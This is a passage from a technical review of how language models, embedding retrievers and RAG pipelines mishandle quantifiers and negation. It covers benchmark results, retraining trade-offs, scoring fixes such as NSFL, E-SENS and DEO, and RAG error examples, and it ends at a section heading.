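Even when the correct answer is undisputed, a model can get a quantifier wrong in different ways. Suppose the premise is "16 of the 30 students passed".

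- A model that ignores the quantifier gives "All students passed" and "No students passed" the same label as "Some students passed".
- A model that misjudges the quantifier's strength distinguishes these sentences but draws a boundary in the wrong place, for example by rejecting "Most students passed".
- A model that misreads scope treats "Not all students passed" as "No students passed", and answers "contradiction" instead of "entailment".

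An overall accuracy score mixes these mistakes together, which makes the older results hard to interpret.

### Quantifiers in standard NLI tests

In the founding study, Cui and colleagues (2022) searched for 11 types of quantifier in the hypotheses of SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI (which people wrote to fool models). About 10% of the hypotheses contained a quantifier, and plain numbers, "all" and "some" made up about 90% of those.

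They then measured the accuracy of two language models trained for NLI. Both did slightly worse on hypotheses with a quantifier than on all hypotheses (83.3% against 84.4% for BERT, and 85.5% against 87.3% for RoBERTa). On XNLI, the multilingual test, two multilingual models did slightly better on hypotheses with a quantifier than on the whole test (73.3% against 72.4%, and 73.0% against 72.3%).

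The problem was larger for "most" than the averages suggest. Of the 78 English hypotheses with that word, 74 came from MultiNLI. BERT labelled about 77% of those 74 correctly, compared with 86% of all MultiNLI pairs, and RoBERTa labelled 82% correctly, compared with 89%. With only 74 examples, chance could account for part of the difference.

Many quantifiers in standard tests, like many negations, hardly matter. BERT correctly labelled 17 of 18 hypotheses that contained a percentage, but Cui and colleagues found that in such cases the premise usually contained the same percentage, so labelling them required little inference.

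### The GQNLI challenge set

Cui and colleagues built GQNLI to test quantifiers that do matter. They wrote 100 pairs of sentences with one to three quantifiers each, choosing hypotheses that RoBERTa got wrong or was unsure about. They then replaced words other than the quantifiers, such as "dogs" with "cats", to make 300 pairs.

The version of RoBERTa used for the selection scored 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing, but the selection was meant to produce a low score. The best of the 11 model versions tested, a DeBERTa model, scored 48%. It had a different architecture but was trained on some of the same data, and may have shared some of RoBERTa's weaknesses. The 300 pairs are 100 problems in three wordings each, so the margin of error on the 48% is roughly ten percentage points.

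Replacing words sometimes changed a model's answer. Another DeBERTa version recognised a contradiction about how many children wore red or green tops, but missed it when the tops were beige and cyan. A model that worked from the quantities would give the same answer both times.

Cui and colleagues conclude that proportional quantifiers such as "most" were generally harder than counting ones, and that negation and subset relations added to the difficulty. Their detailed results only partly support this. The best model was right on 67% of the items with "most" but only 29% of those with "between", a counting quantifier. Ten of the 11 versions scored higher on items with a negation than on the whole set. Some scored 0% on particular combinations of a negation and a quantifier, but a combination could have as few as three examples.

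The evidence on subsets is stronger, since items involving them were harder for seven of the 11 versions. In one such item, the premise mentions six dogs and then describes five of them running. The hypothesis "One dog sits" is neutral because the premise doesn't specify what the sixth dog is doing. A model has to recognize that the five dogs are among the six, which is a separate skill from understanding a quantifier.

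Some labels also depend on definitions that ordinary speakers may not share. One premise is that between 50% and 65% of Americans worry about global warming. In the answer key, this entails that "a few people from America" do not worry. That group would contain over 100 million people, which many speakers wouldn't call "a few". Two of the researchers labelled the items and agreed closely, but they used the same definitions.

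GQNLI scores for current language models do not seem to be available. The 48% figure is for models that are now obsolete, and the newer evidence comes from tests designed differently.

### Did larger models get worse at "most"?

One of those designs led to a claim that larger language models understand "most" less well than smaller ones. Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, based it on published word probabilities from models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of them versions of GPT-3. The 960 test sentences begin with phrases such as "Most postmen carry" or "Few postmen carry" and end with a typical word ("mail") or an atypical one ("oil"). The measure is surprisal, which is higher for less likely words:

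S(word) = −log p(word | preceding words)

The researchers who collected these probabilities counted a model as correct on "few" if it gave "oil" a lower surprisal than "mail" after "Few postmen carry". By this measure, larger models did worse on "few". Gupta removed the quantifiers and got almost the same pattern, so the measure mainly tracked how strongly a model associates postmen with mail. Larger models learn such associations better.

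Gupta therefore compared the same word in different contexts. In the first test, "mail" should be less surprising after "Most postmen carry" than after "Few postmen carry", and "oil" more surprising. Larger models did better on this, reaching about 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The second test used the phrase without a quantifier as its baseline, so a model was correct on "most" with a typical word if

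S(mail | Most postmen carry) < S(mail | Postmen carry)

For "oil", the inequality is reversed. Larger models did worse on this second test, and the claim about "most" is based on that result.

The baseline is a weak point, because "Postmen carry mail" is already a general statement about postmen. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) describes an experiment with children and adults that shows how strong such statements are. People more readily applied a new property to another bear after hearing that "bears" have it than after hearing that "some bears" do, and most readily after hearing that "all bears" do. "Most postmen carry mail" suggests that a few postmen don't, so it is unclear why adding "most" should make "mail" more likely.

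Suppose a model gives "mail" a probability of 0.30 after "Postmen carry", 0.25 after "Most postmen carry" and 0.10 after "Few postmen carry". This order is sensible, and the model passes the first test but fails the second. Larger models may have failed more often because their probabilities followed this pattern, not because they interpreted "most" less accurately.

Sun and Venant (2026) point out in *Q-COMP* that these tests are also limited because they rely on general knowledge, such as the link between postmen and mail, and do not supply a context that settles the answer. Word probabilities also reflect what people tend to write, and people rarely write about postmen and oil. The claim is therefore little evidence of whether a model can judge a statement with "most" against given facts, and it is based on models that are no longer current.

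### Tests that supply the facts

Padmanabhan and colleagues told ten vision-language models, which accept both images and text, that 20 of the 20 blocks on a table were red, and asked "Are all of the blocks on the table red?" Many of the models performed at or below chance. When only 12 blocks were red, all ten models correctly answered "no" nearly every time. This suggests that many of them tended to answer "no" to questions with "all" regardless of the numbers. If the test had included only cases where the correct answer was "no", they would have seemed to understand "all" almost perfectly.

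Only two of the ten models, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B, did well on all the preliminary tests, in text and in images. Padmanabhan and colleagues then told these two models that all bears, some bears or simply "bears" have a certain hormone, for example, and asked whether "my bear" has it. Both models gave "yes" the highest probability after "all bears" and the lowest after "some bears", with "bears" in between, the same order as in people. In the middle layers of the larger model, sentences with "every" lay close to those with "all", and sentences with "certain" lay close to those with "some", so the model had learned something more general than the individual words. The result can't be extended to the other eight models, which had failed the preliminary tests.

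Models can also misjudge the strength of quantifiers they choose themselves. In *Quantification and Object Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) tested 240 people and five models in six languages, using images of black squares among white circles. Each had to estimate the share of squares and describe it with "a few", "some", "many" or "most". Use of "most" peaked at shares of 91% to 100% among people, but between 51% and 70% for the two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V.

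The human figure is probably higher because the options didn't include "all" or "nearly all", but the models had the same choices. Using "most" for 60% is correct by the logical definition, but it could mislead someone who reads in a model's summary that most patients recovered and expects a figure above 90%. GPT-4o also sometimes chose "most" when its own estimate was below half, which breaks the definition and can't be explained by miscounting the squares.

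Sun and Venant come closest to testing scope. In their French test, a model is given a description of six connected shapes and must identify every shape that fits a phrase such as "triangle connected to all the diamonds connected to at least one circle". GPT-4o found exactly the right shapes 98% of the time when the phrase had one quantifier, 71% with two and 30% with four. It could evidently interpret individual quantifiers but had trouble combining them.

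For phrases with two quantifiers, 36 of the 41 errors analysed had the same cause. For example, one phrase asked for diamonds connected to no square of a certain kind, in a scene without any squares. Every diamond fitted the phrase because there were no squares to be connected to. GPT-4o correctly noted that no diamond could be connected to a square, but concluded that no diamond fitted the phrase, in effect applying the "no" to the diamonds instead of the squares. It made this kind of mistake in 36 of the 58 cases where no shape fitted the part of the phrase after "no".

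GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. This test did not include Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which made no mistakes on the artificial rules of NAF-Bench. A simpler test of scope would give models the statement that 16 of 30 students passed and have them judge "Not all of the students passed", which is true, and "None of the students passed", which is false. It should leave out the ambiguous "All of the students did not pass".

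## Attempts to repair retrieval and what they cost

Attempts to repair how retrieval models handle negation also provide evidence about why they mishandle it, because each explanation predicts a different result. If encoders see too few examples of "not" in training, adding more should help. If one vector has too little room for both topic and negation, adding those examples should make ordinary search worse. If the embedding already contains the negation but the score gives it too little weight, a different scoring formula should help without retraining.

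### Training on NevIR

Van den Elsen and colleagues trained four types of model on NevIR's 948 training pairs. The pairwise accuracy of a bi-encoder, multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1, rose from 11.1% to 50.1%, and that of the cross-encoder MonoT5-base rose from 34.9% to 71.3%. After training, ColBERTv1 scored close to the bi-encoder, and Mistral-7B, used as a listwise reranker, scored close to the cross-encoder. A lack of training examples therefore explains a good part of the low 2023 scores, even for models with a single vector per text.

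The gain came with a large drop in ordinary search performance. Van den Elsen and colleagues measured this on 500 MS MARCO queries with MRR@10, the average over all queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the top ten contain none. After training, the bi-encoder scored 0.06 and the cross-encoder 0.16. In a similar experiment by Petcu and colleagues, the same bi-encoder still scored 0.35 after its first pass through the NevIR data.

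After training on NevIR, the bi-encoder no longer matched exact terms on one MS MARCO query, and it ranked passages about other well-known people above passages about the person in the query. This may be because both paragraphs in a NevIR pair are about the same subject, so matching the name in the query never helps to tell them apart.

Part of the damage can be avoided by changing which saved version of the model is kept after training. The usual rule is to keep the version with the best NevIR score on validation data. Van den Elsen and colleagues instead kept the one with the highest average of pairwise accuracy and MRR@10.

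| Model | Version kept | NevIR | MS MARCO (MRR@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | Best on NevIR | 50.1% | 0.06 |
| Bi-encoder | Best average | 48.9% | 0.20 |
| Cross-encoder | Best on NevIR | 71.3% | 0.16 |
| Cross-encoder | Best average | 71.6% | 0.30 |

The new rule lowers the bi-encoder's NevIR score by about one point and doesn't lower the cross-encoder's. But an MRR@10 of 0.20 is still far below 0.35, and few search engines could accept that loss for the sake of rare queries.

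Petcu and colleagues tracked the bi-encoder over 20 training passes on each of three sets of about 2,000 examples: NevIR, passages they had generated to cover every type of negation in their taxonomy, and a mixture of both.

| Training data | NevIR, 1 pass | NevIR, 20 passes | MRR@10, 1 pass | MRR@10, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 12% | 52% | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Generated | 34% | 40% | 0.33 | 0.03 |
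| Mixture | 36% | 50% | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Petcu and colleagues stress that the generated data does more harm to ordinary search in the end. The first pass, however, raised the bi-encoder's NevIR score from about 11% to 34% and left MRR@10 at 0.33. The next 19 passes added six points on NevIR and lowered MRR@10 by 0.30. This is one encoder and one training run, but it suggests that much of the collapse comes from repeating a small, narrow dataset many times, and that a moderate improvement on negation can come with little harm to ordinary search.

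The results for other types of model also make it unlikely that a lack of room in the vector is the whole cause. MonoT5-base's ordinary ranking suffered badly too, even though it reads the query and document together and doesn't have to fit a document into one vector. Some of the loss must be forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the model learned before. Mistral-7B did not forget in Petcu and colleagues' experiment, where its MRR@10 rose from 0.53 after one pass to 0.60 after 20, although it only had to reorder candidates that BM25 had already found. ColBERT's ordinary ranking also declined less than the bi-encoder's, but it may have changed less because its learning rate in van den Elsen and colleagues' experiment was about a seventh of the bi-encoder's.

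### What carries over to other negations

A model that had learned what "not" means should improve on any test of negation. But only MonoT5-base improved on either NevIR or ExcluIR after training on the other. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained on both datasets at once, all four types of model reached or came close to their best score on each. The models can evidently learn both skills, but for most of them learning one doesn't improve the other. Part of the bi-encoder's rise to 50% probably comes from learning how NevIR's paragraph pairs differ.

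Training on single sentences sometimes transfers better. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, built about 69,000 sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. Many of the negations came from Wikipedia claims and their refutations. For others, a program found the main verb and added or removed a "not", turning "I enjoyed it so much" into "I did not enjoy it so much". They retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 on these pairs to produce NegMPNet.

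*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* starts from the same encoder but uses more varied data. GPT-3.5 negated each sentence in four ways: by negating the verb ("is not flying"), by using a word like "no" or "nobody", by adding an affix, and by replacing the main verb or adjective with an opposite ("is grounded"). It also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, such as "A yellow and black plane is reportedly flying". This turned 31,000 sentences into 248,000 training examples, each with a hedged version as the right match and a negated version as the wrong one. The retrained encoder is called HedgeMPNet.

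In one example, the original encoder gave "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". HedgeMPNet gave 0.39 and 0.85. The next table compares the three encoders. MTEB is a large collection of embedding tests, and search is only one of its tasks.

| Encoder | NevIR | ExcluIR | MTEB average | MTEB retrieval |
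|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.1% | 69.3% | 58.8 | 43.1 |
| NegMPNet | 18.1% | 46.8% | 56.8 | 36.1 |
| HedgeMPNet | 40.6% | 73.1% | 57.1 | 35.8 |

HedgeMPNet improved on both NevIR and ExcluIR without training on either. NegMPNet improved slightly on NevIR but fell below chance (50%) on ExcluIR, so learning to tell a sentence from its negation can make a model worse at exclusion queries. The HedgeMPNet paper credits the variety of its negations. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in their sources and in what counts as a correct match.

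None of these studies shows whether such training helps with "all" or "most". Petcu and colleagues included quantifiers in their generated data, but they tested the retrained models on NevIR, which contains very few.

### Two results that seem to clash

Ralev and colleagues found that retrieval reliably gets worse when encoders are taught to reject near-misses. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, by contrast, reports large gains on negation with comparable general performance.

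Ralev and colleagues trained two versions of each of four encoders. They trained one only on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, and the other on a mixture in which 19.2% of the examples were near-misses. The near-misses were split equally among negations, reversed spatial relations, and changes in word order or in which word a modifier belongs to. They tested both versions on NanoBEIR, a set of small search collections that neither version had been trained on.

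| Encoder | Ordinary training (nDCG@10) | With near-misses (nDCG@10) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

Most of the disagreement between these results disappears when only retrieval scores are compared. HedgeMPNet's average over all MTEB tasks fell by only 1.7 points because gains in classification made up for losses elsewhere, but its retrieval score fell by 17%, about twice the loss of Ralev and colleagues' small encoders. NegMPNet's retrieval score also fell, by 16%, although Anschütz and colleagues conclude from its overall average that their training doesn't harm general quality.

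The 17% figure is approximate. The retrieval scores for the original encoder and NegMPNet match those of Anschütz and colleagues, who left out seven retrieval datasets because of errors, and HedgeMPNet's average may cover a different set. But a second comparison, on a smaller selection of MTEB tasks, also shows a fall, from 48.5 to 34.6 (29%).

All three groups used the contrastive loss described earlier, with the negated sentence as an additional wrong answer, so the loss function can't explain any remaining difference.

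Ralev and colleagues used each sentence as its own right match. A sentence always has a cosine of 1 with itself, so these examples can only train the encoder to push other texts away and contain no information about which rewordings to keep close. HedgeMPNet, by contrast, was trained to pull hedged versions closer. Training on hedges without negations left retrieval intact (48.8 on the smaller selection), while training on negations without hedges reduced it to 30.9. Adding the hedges to the negations raised it only to 34.6.

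The loss also rewards a much larger separation than a search engine needs. Take one of Ralev and colleagues' near-miss examples, with their temperature of 0.1, and ignore the rest of the batch. If the near-miss has a cosine of c with the sentence, the loss is

L = log [ 1 + exp((c − 1)/0.1) ]

This is about 0.47 at a cosine of 0.95, 0.13 at 0.8 and 0.007 at 0.5. In the simple encoder from the section on single vectors, a cosine of 0.8 between a sentence and its denial was enough to rank paraphrases first, and reaching it took a tenth of the vector's squared length. The loss continues to lower the cosine below 0.8, and reaching 0.5 takes a quarter of the squared length. A loss that stopped at a modest margin might therefore preserve some of the topic information, but neither study tried one.

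Ralev and colleagues' own comparison also has weaknesses. They trained both versions of each encoder for the same time, typically about four minutes, so the version trained with near-misses probably saw about a fifth fewer ordinary examples. They compared the two retrained versions only with each other, not with the original encoder. The 40% loss comes from the only medium-sized encoder they tested, so it is unclear whether larger encoders generally lose more or whether the settings were wrong for this one.

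Both studies support the view that retraining a general encoder on negation harms search, and the theorem about single vectors predicts a conflict of this kind. They don't show that the harm has to be as large as 17% or 40%. Retraining can be worthwhile for tasks other than search. HedgeMPNet classified text better than the original encoder did, especially by sentiment, where a "not" often decides the answer.

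### Subtracting the opposite query

If the negation is in the embedding but carries too little weight, it should be possible to amplify it with the encoder left as it is. *NSFL* does this on NevIR with one line of arithmetic. For a negated query q₂ and its un-negated twin q₁, the new score of a document d is

score(d) = 2 s(q₂, d) − s(q₁, d)

where s is the ordinary similarity. The un-negated query keeps its usual score. In the notation used for NevIR, m is the average of the two queries and h is half their difference, so q₂ = m − h and 2q₂ − q₁ = m − 3h. The formula leaves what the queries share unchanged and triples the effect of what distinguishes them.

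Suppose the first paragraph has an advantage of 0.03 on what the queries share, and the difference between the queries adds 0.015 to its lead on its own query and subtracts 0.015 on the negated query. It then leads by 0.045 on its own query, but it also leads by 0.015 on the negated query, where it should come second. With the new score, its lead on the negated query is 0.03 − 0.045 = −0.015, so it correctly comes second.

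| Encoder | Pairwise accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 25.6% | 50.8% |
| E5-base | 19.1% | 43.8% |
| LogiCoL-E5 (trained on logical queries) | 11.7% | 31.0% |

BGE-Large scored 50.8% on NevIR, reaching the level of a bi-encoder trained on that benchmark, with no change to its parameters and hence no loss on other queries. This is strong evidence that its embeddings contain usable information about the negation. It is weaker evidence that the method would work in a search engine, because the method also uses the opposite query, which the benchmark supplies. A person who types "Which countries did not replace nickel?" doesn't also type the opposite question. The score therefore isn't comparable with the NevIR scores of models that receive one query at a time.

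For requests of the form "A but not B", *NSFL* uses a similar idea. It compares a document's score for A alone with its score for A and B together. If adding B raises the score, the document probably contains B, and the method subtracts the rise:

score(A but not B) = s(A) − [s(A and B) − s(A)] = 2 s(A) − s(A and B)

In one example, the image-text model BLIP scores a picture of a dog and a man at 0.35 for "dog", 0.44 for "dog and man" and 0.27 for "dog and giraffe". The formula correctly gives the picture a higher score for "dog but not giraffe" (0.43) than for "dog but not man" (0.26). When BLIP is given the words "dog but not giraffe" directly, it scores the picture at 0.26, almost the same as for "dog and giraffe". The full method subtracts more for documents that match the excluded term well, and it includes a safeguard for documents that match the combination worse than either part.

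On QUEST, scores for "A but not B" queries improved by 19% to 73%, depending on the encoder, but remained low. BGE-Large's mean average precision, which is 1 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one, rose from 0.050 to 0.075. Here too, the method relied on knowing the parts of the query and how they combine.

### Penalising what the query excludes

Kim and colleagues, in *E-SENS*, obtain the unwanted part from the user's query. GPT-4o mini reads the query and writes a short "trap" query for whatever it excludes. For the earlier query about Friday Harbor Airport, the trap is "Dayton International Airport". Similarity to the trap then lowers a document's score:

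score(d) = s(q, d) − β s(trap, d)

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example, the tulip page scored 0.95 and the daffodil page 0.63 for "flowers besides tulips". If the trap points only along the tulip dimension, it scores 0.71 with the tulip page and 0 with the daffodil page. The daffodil page then ranks higher once β exceeds about 0.45. A smaller penalty narrows the gap but leaves the tulip page ahead.

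The effect on ExcluIR is similarly gradual. The table gives the share of queries for which each document ranked in the top five of the full collection.

| Penalty β | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large: wanted | Unwanted | Qwen3-Embedding-4B: wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 88.6% | 94.2% | 73.6% |
| 0.1 | 94.2% | 81.1% | 94.2% | 64.5% |
| 0.2 | 93.9% | 68.9% | 94.0% | 54.1% |
| 0.3 | 93.9% | 54.4% | 93.8% | 43.5% |

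Up to β = 0.3, the penalty removes many unwanted documents with almost no loss of wanted ones. At β = 1, the share of unwanted documents drops to about 3%, averaged over several cut-offs, but the share of wanted documents also falls, to between 78% and 84%.

On ExcluIR, deleting the exclusion from the query removed more unwanted documents than any of these moderate penalties. But the BoolQuestions results showed that deletion fails when the unwanted passage also answers the rest of the query, so a search engine that has to handle both kinds of query needs some form of penalty.

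Kim and colleagues inspected cases in which the penalty fell on a correct document. Some of these documents mention the excluded thing in passing, as when a film's page lists an actor whom the query excludes. A penalty on whole documents can't distinguish a passing mention from the main subject. Other correct documents closely resemble an unwanted one, as when the two describe different adaptations of the same work.

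### Moving the query vector

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DEO*, change the query's embedding before the search. A language model, GPT-4.1-nano, splits the query into several positive sub-queries for what the user wants and several negative ones for what the user excludes. Starting from the original embedding o, an optimiser then adjusts a vector u to reduce

L(u) = λₚ · mean ‖u − pᵢ‖² − λₙ · mean ‖u − nⱼ‖² + λₒ ‖u − o‖²

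where pᵢ and nⱼ are the embeddings of the positive and negative sub-queries. The three terms pull the query towards the positive sub-queries, push it away from the negative ones and keep it near its starting point. For text, Lee and colleagues set λₚ = λₙ = 1 and λₒ = 0.2 and stop after 20 steps.

The loss is simple enough to solve by hand. With these weights, setting its derivative to zero gives

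u = o + 5(p̄ − n̄)

where p̄ and n̄ are the averages of the positive and negative embeddings. DEO therefore moves the query towards a weighted sum. Since a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, searching with this vector adds a bonus for similarity to the positive sub-queries and subtracts a penalty for similarity to the negative ones, much as in E-SENS. The number of steps controls how far the query moves. Results stayed about the same between 20 and 50 steps and declined beyond 100. When Lee and colleagues doubled λₙ, the loss no longer had a minimum, so the query could have moved away without limit, yet the result after 20 steps was almost unchanged.

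DEO raised BGE-Large's mean average precision from 0.630 to 0.733 on NegConstraint, Xu and colleagues' test of negative constraints. One query asked how juries judge journalism but excluded the Pulitzer Prize for History. Before the adjustment, the page on that prize ranked first and the correct page ranked sixth. DEO moved the correct page to first.

Lee and colleagues argue that the gain comes from the optimisation rather than from splitting the query. Their evidence is that splitting alone raised mean average precision for another encoder, BGE-M3, only from 0.637 to between 0.645 and 0.664, compared with 0.738 for the full method. But both versions of that control used the negative sub-queries as things to search for. A control with only the positive sub-queries would be more informative, because they add related terms that the user didn't type, which can improve a search even when the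 query excludes nothing.

DEO helped much less on NevIR, raising BGE-Large from 25.5% to 27.8%, whereas *NSFL* raised the same encoder from nearly the same starting point to 50.8%. The main reason is probably that NSFL was given the exact opposite of each negated query as its twin, while DEO used a language model's guess at the unwanted content. Running NSFL with generated twins would show how much of its gain remains without the exact opposites. Until someone does that, two or three points is the better estimate of how much this kind of repair would improve a search engine's score on NevIR.

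Kim and colleagues argue in *Know-Thy-Not* that correcting the query only dilutes the excluded concept, because removing the "dog" component from a query doesn't lower the ranking of results about dogs below neutral. This objection applies to methods that only remove the component, but E-SENS and DEO can make it negative. Neutrality may also be enough in some collections. In a test in *NSFL*, removing the component for B from the query for A raised mean average precision on "A but not B" image searches from 0.323 to 0.639, compared with 0.514 for NSFL's own formula. Most photographs that match A may not contain B anyway.

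All these methods take little computation once the query has been split into parts. DEO's 20 steps took 0.016 seconds on an ordinary processor, and NSFL can rescore 1,000 candidates in microseconds. Those times exclude the extra passes through the encoder and the language model call that splits the query, which will usually take far longer. The split can also be wrong. GPT-4.1-mini judged DEO's sub-queries correct for 92% of the NegConstraint queries, but that test is built around negative constraints, so the result is little evidence of how often a language model would find an exclusion in an ordinary query.

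### Checking the candidates

A search engine can also leave the first search alone and examine its results more closely. Ralev and colleagues tested small "verifiers" that compare a query and a candidate token by token. A verifier receives a table of similarities, with one row for each query token and one column for each candidate token:

Mᵢⱼ = cos(qᵢ, cⱼ)

Late interaction is the simplest useful verifier. It averages the highest value in each row of the table, which gives the MaxSim score divided by the number of query tokens. The learned verifiers were a small convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in the table, and a small Transformer, which can relate distant parts of the table.

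With the encoder left unchanged, MaxSim was the best and most consistent method for reordering the top 100 results on NanoBEIR. It failed on the 5,964 near-miss pairs that Ralev and colleagues had held out from training, where it scored edited sentences almost as high as identical ones. Both results follow from the formula, because relevant documents and near-misses both usually contain a good match for each word in the query. For the query "the dog bit the man", every word has a match in "the man bit the dog", and the row maximum does not depend on where that match is.

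The effect of negation depends on which text contains it. Suppose the words' vectors don't depend on their context. If the candidate only adds a "not" to the query, every query word still has a perfect match, and the score stays at 1. If the candidate lacks only the "not" in a ten-word query, the best match for "not" might be 0.3, and the score falls to (9 + 0.3)/10 = 0.93, which is still higher than many good paraphrases would score.

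MaxSim can capture some negation. ColBERT, which uses it, reached about 50% on NevIR after training, because context changes the token vectors and training can enlarge that change. A small score difference is enough to rank one document above another, but a near-miss can only be rejected if it scores clearly below real paraphrases.

The learned verifiers gave near-misses much lower scores. The small Transformer did best when Ralev and colleagues trained it together with the encoder, and this combination also produced the largest and most reliable gains in reordering search results. Joint training may matter for negation because the table contains only similarities. An extra "not" and an extra "really" both produce a column without a strong match, so a verifier can tell them apart only if the encoder gives them different patterns of similarity.

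The test has gaps that also arose in the one-word experiments. It includes only the average score for near-misses, without the scores for paraphrases, so a verifier that gave every pair a low score would look perfect. The NanoBEIR results make that unlikely, though they measure how well a verifier finds relevant passages rather than whether it accepts paraphrases. The near-misses also come from the same generated collection as the training pairs, so the verifiers may do worse on other kinds of edits.

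Ralev and colleagues describe their verifiers as needing far less computation than a cross-encoder but give no timings. The network is small, but obtaining the token vectors takes more storage or computation. For MiniLM, a 128-token text needs 128 vectors of 384 numbers, or about 98 kilobytes at two bytes per number, compared with less than one kilobyte for a single vector. A million such documents would take up about 98 gigabytes instead of 0.8. Running the encoder on all 100 candidates for every query avoids this storage but loses much of the saving over a small cross-encoder.

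A full cross-encoder or a language model remains the more thoroughly tested second stage. In 2023, Weller and colleagues wrote that computationally intensive cross-encoders were necessary but not sufficient for good results on negation, and advised adding negation to training data. Later results support this advice, particularly for the second stage. In Petcu and colleagues' experiment, Mistral-7B reached 78% on NevIR with no loss in ordinary ranking. Training a reranker also leaves the first search unchanged.

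Further training may bring only small gains to a model that already does well. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* also used its data to train Llama-3-8B and tested the model on choosing between NevIR's two paragraphs. Its score rose from 74.0% to 78.1%, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 75.4% to 67.1%. The starting score is surprisingly high. Van den Elsen and colleagues measured only 29.7% for a Llama model of similar size, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed considerably. The loss in mathematics wouldn't matter in a copy used only for reranking, but a system that uses the same model to rerank and write answers would have to accept it.

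## Effects in retrieval-augmented generation

A better reranker helps users only if it changes the answers they get. In a RAG system, a lost "not" can do harm at four points. Take the search for countries that kept nickel coins:

- The search fetches only the paragraph in which the United States and Canada gave up nickel.
- The search finds the right paragraph, but texts with the opposite claim take all ten places, so it never reaches the reader (the language model that writes the answer).
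- The reader receives the right paragraph and overlooks "except".
- A groundedness check, which compares the answer with the retrieved text, passes the wrong answer.

Better handling of negation would only partly fix the groundedness check. If the reader model accurately restates the wrong retrieved paragraph, its answer follows from the retrieved text, so even a perfect check will pass it.

Questions with "all" are also difficult because one counterexample is enough to answer "no", but the reader needs every relevant document to confirm a "yes". Suppose one of a company's 40 factories failed its safety inspection, and a manager asks whether all of them passed. If the search retrieves ten of the 40 inspection reports without regard to the result, it misses the failed inspection 75% of the time, and every report the reader receives then supports the wrong answer.

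### One hundred negated queries

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A system receives 100 negated queries, and for each one the collection contains a right document and an opposite one. The first search puts the opposite document on top for 60 queries. The reranker corrects half of these, which leaves 30. Only the top document goes to the reader, which notices the mismatch in 70% of the 30 cases and declines to answer. The other nine users get a wrong answer:

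100 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 9

This calculation is optimistic because it leaves out cases where the reranker makes a correct ranking wrong or the reader misreads a right document. If the reader misread 5% of the 70 right documents, there would be three or four more wrong answers. The stages may also fail on the same queries, since rerankers and readers are often similar language models. If the reader caught only 40% of the errors that the reranker missed, 18 answers would be wrong.

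If both documents reach the reader, their order matters much less, and the result depends mainly on which one the reader relies on.

| What reaches the reader | Right | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top document only | 70 | 21 | 9 |
| Both, and the reader chooses correctly 95% of the time | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Both, and the reader chooses correctly 85% of the time | 85 | 0 | 15 |

The reader has to choose correctly more than 91% of the time to give fewer than nine wrong answers. Given both paragraphs of each NevIR pair, o3-mini ordered them correctly for both queries in 77.3% of pairs. If it got one query right in each remaining pair, it was right on about 89% of queries, just below the required 91%. Newer models probably exceed that level.

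Most real systems pass several documents to the reader, so it will often receive both the wanted and the unwanted document. For example, the ExcluIR results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large imply that both were in the top five for at least 82.6% of the queries.

No published study seems to have followed negated queries from the first search to the final answer and counted the errors at each stage. The rates for rerankers and readers come from separate tests on different texts, so multiplying them gives only a rough idea of how errors combine. The evidence from whole systems consists of individual cases and of evaluations that don't report negation separately.

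### The seizure answer

In Google's seizure advice, the search worked, but Google extracted the list without its "do not". The list that Weller and colleagues reproduce also recommended mouth-to-mouth breathing during the seizure. The item about putting something in the person's mouth even kept the page's warning that this can cause tooth or jaw injuries.

Weller and colleagues use the case to motivate a test of ranking, but a search engine with a perfect NevIR score could have made the same mistake. A RAG system that splits pages into short passages before indexing them could have made it too. If "do not" is in a heading and the list falls into the next passage, that passage contains no negation. A groundedness check against that passage alone would also approve the advice, since every item appears in it word for word. Repeating the heading in each passage would prevent this.

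*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the start of a passage cut off the answer. A user asked what platform a travel company had introduced in April 2019. The passage began just after the sentence that called it an online booking platform, and the system answered that the platform was "not specified".

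### Missing evidence read as a denial

A reader model can also introduce a negation that appears in no document. In another example from Leung and colleagues, a user asked how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising. The system replied that the company "did not raise any funds", when it should have replied that it couldn't answer.

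This is negation as failure, the convention tested in NAF-Bench, but it doesn't hold here. Ten retrieved passages are not a complete record, as a timetable is, so a claim's absence from them is only weak evidence that it is false.

The generator can lack information because an earlier stage dropped it. One user asked which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The search found both sentences, eight years and four years, but the reranker scored the passage with the eight-year sentence too low to pass it on. The system then named the defendant with the four-year sentence, while stating that it had no information on the other. Leung and colleagues note that errors early in a pipeline lead to others later. They sort errors into 16 types by the stage that causes them, but none is specific to negation or quantifiers, so they give no error rate for either.

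### Searching for contradicting evidence

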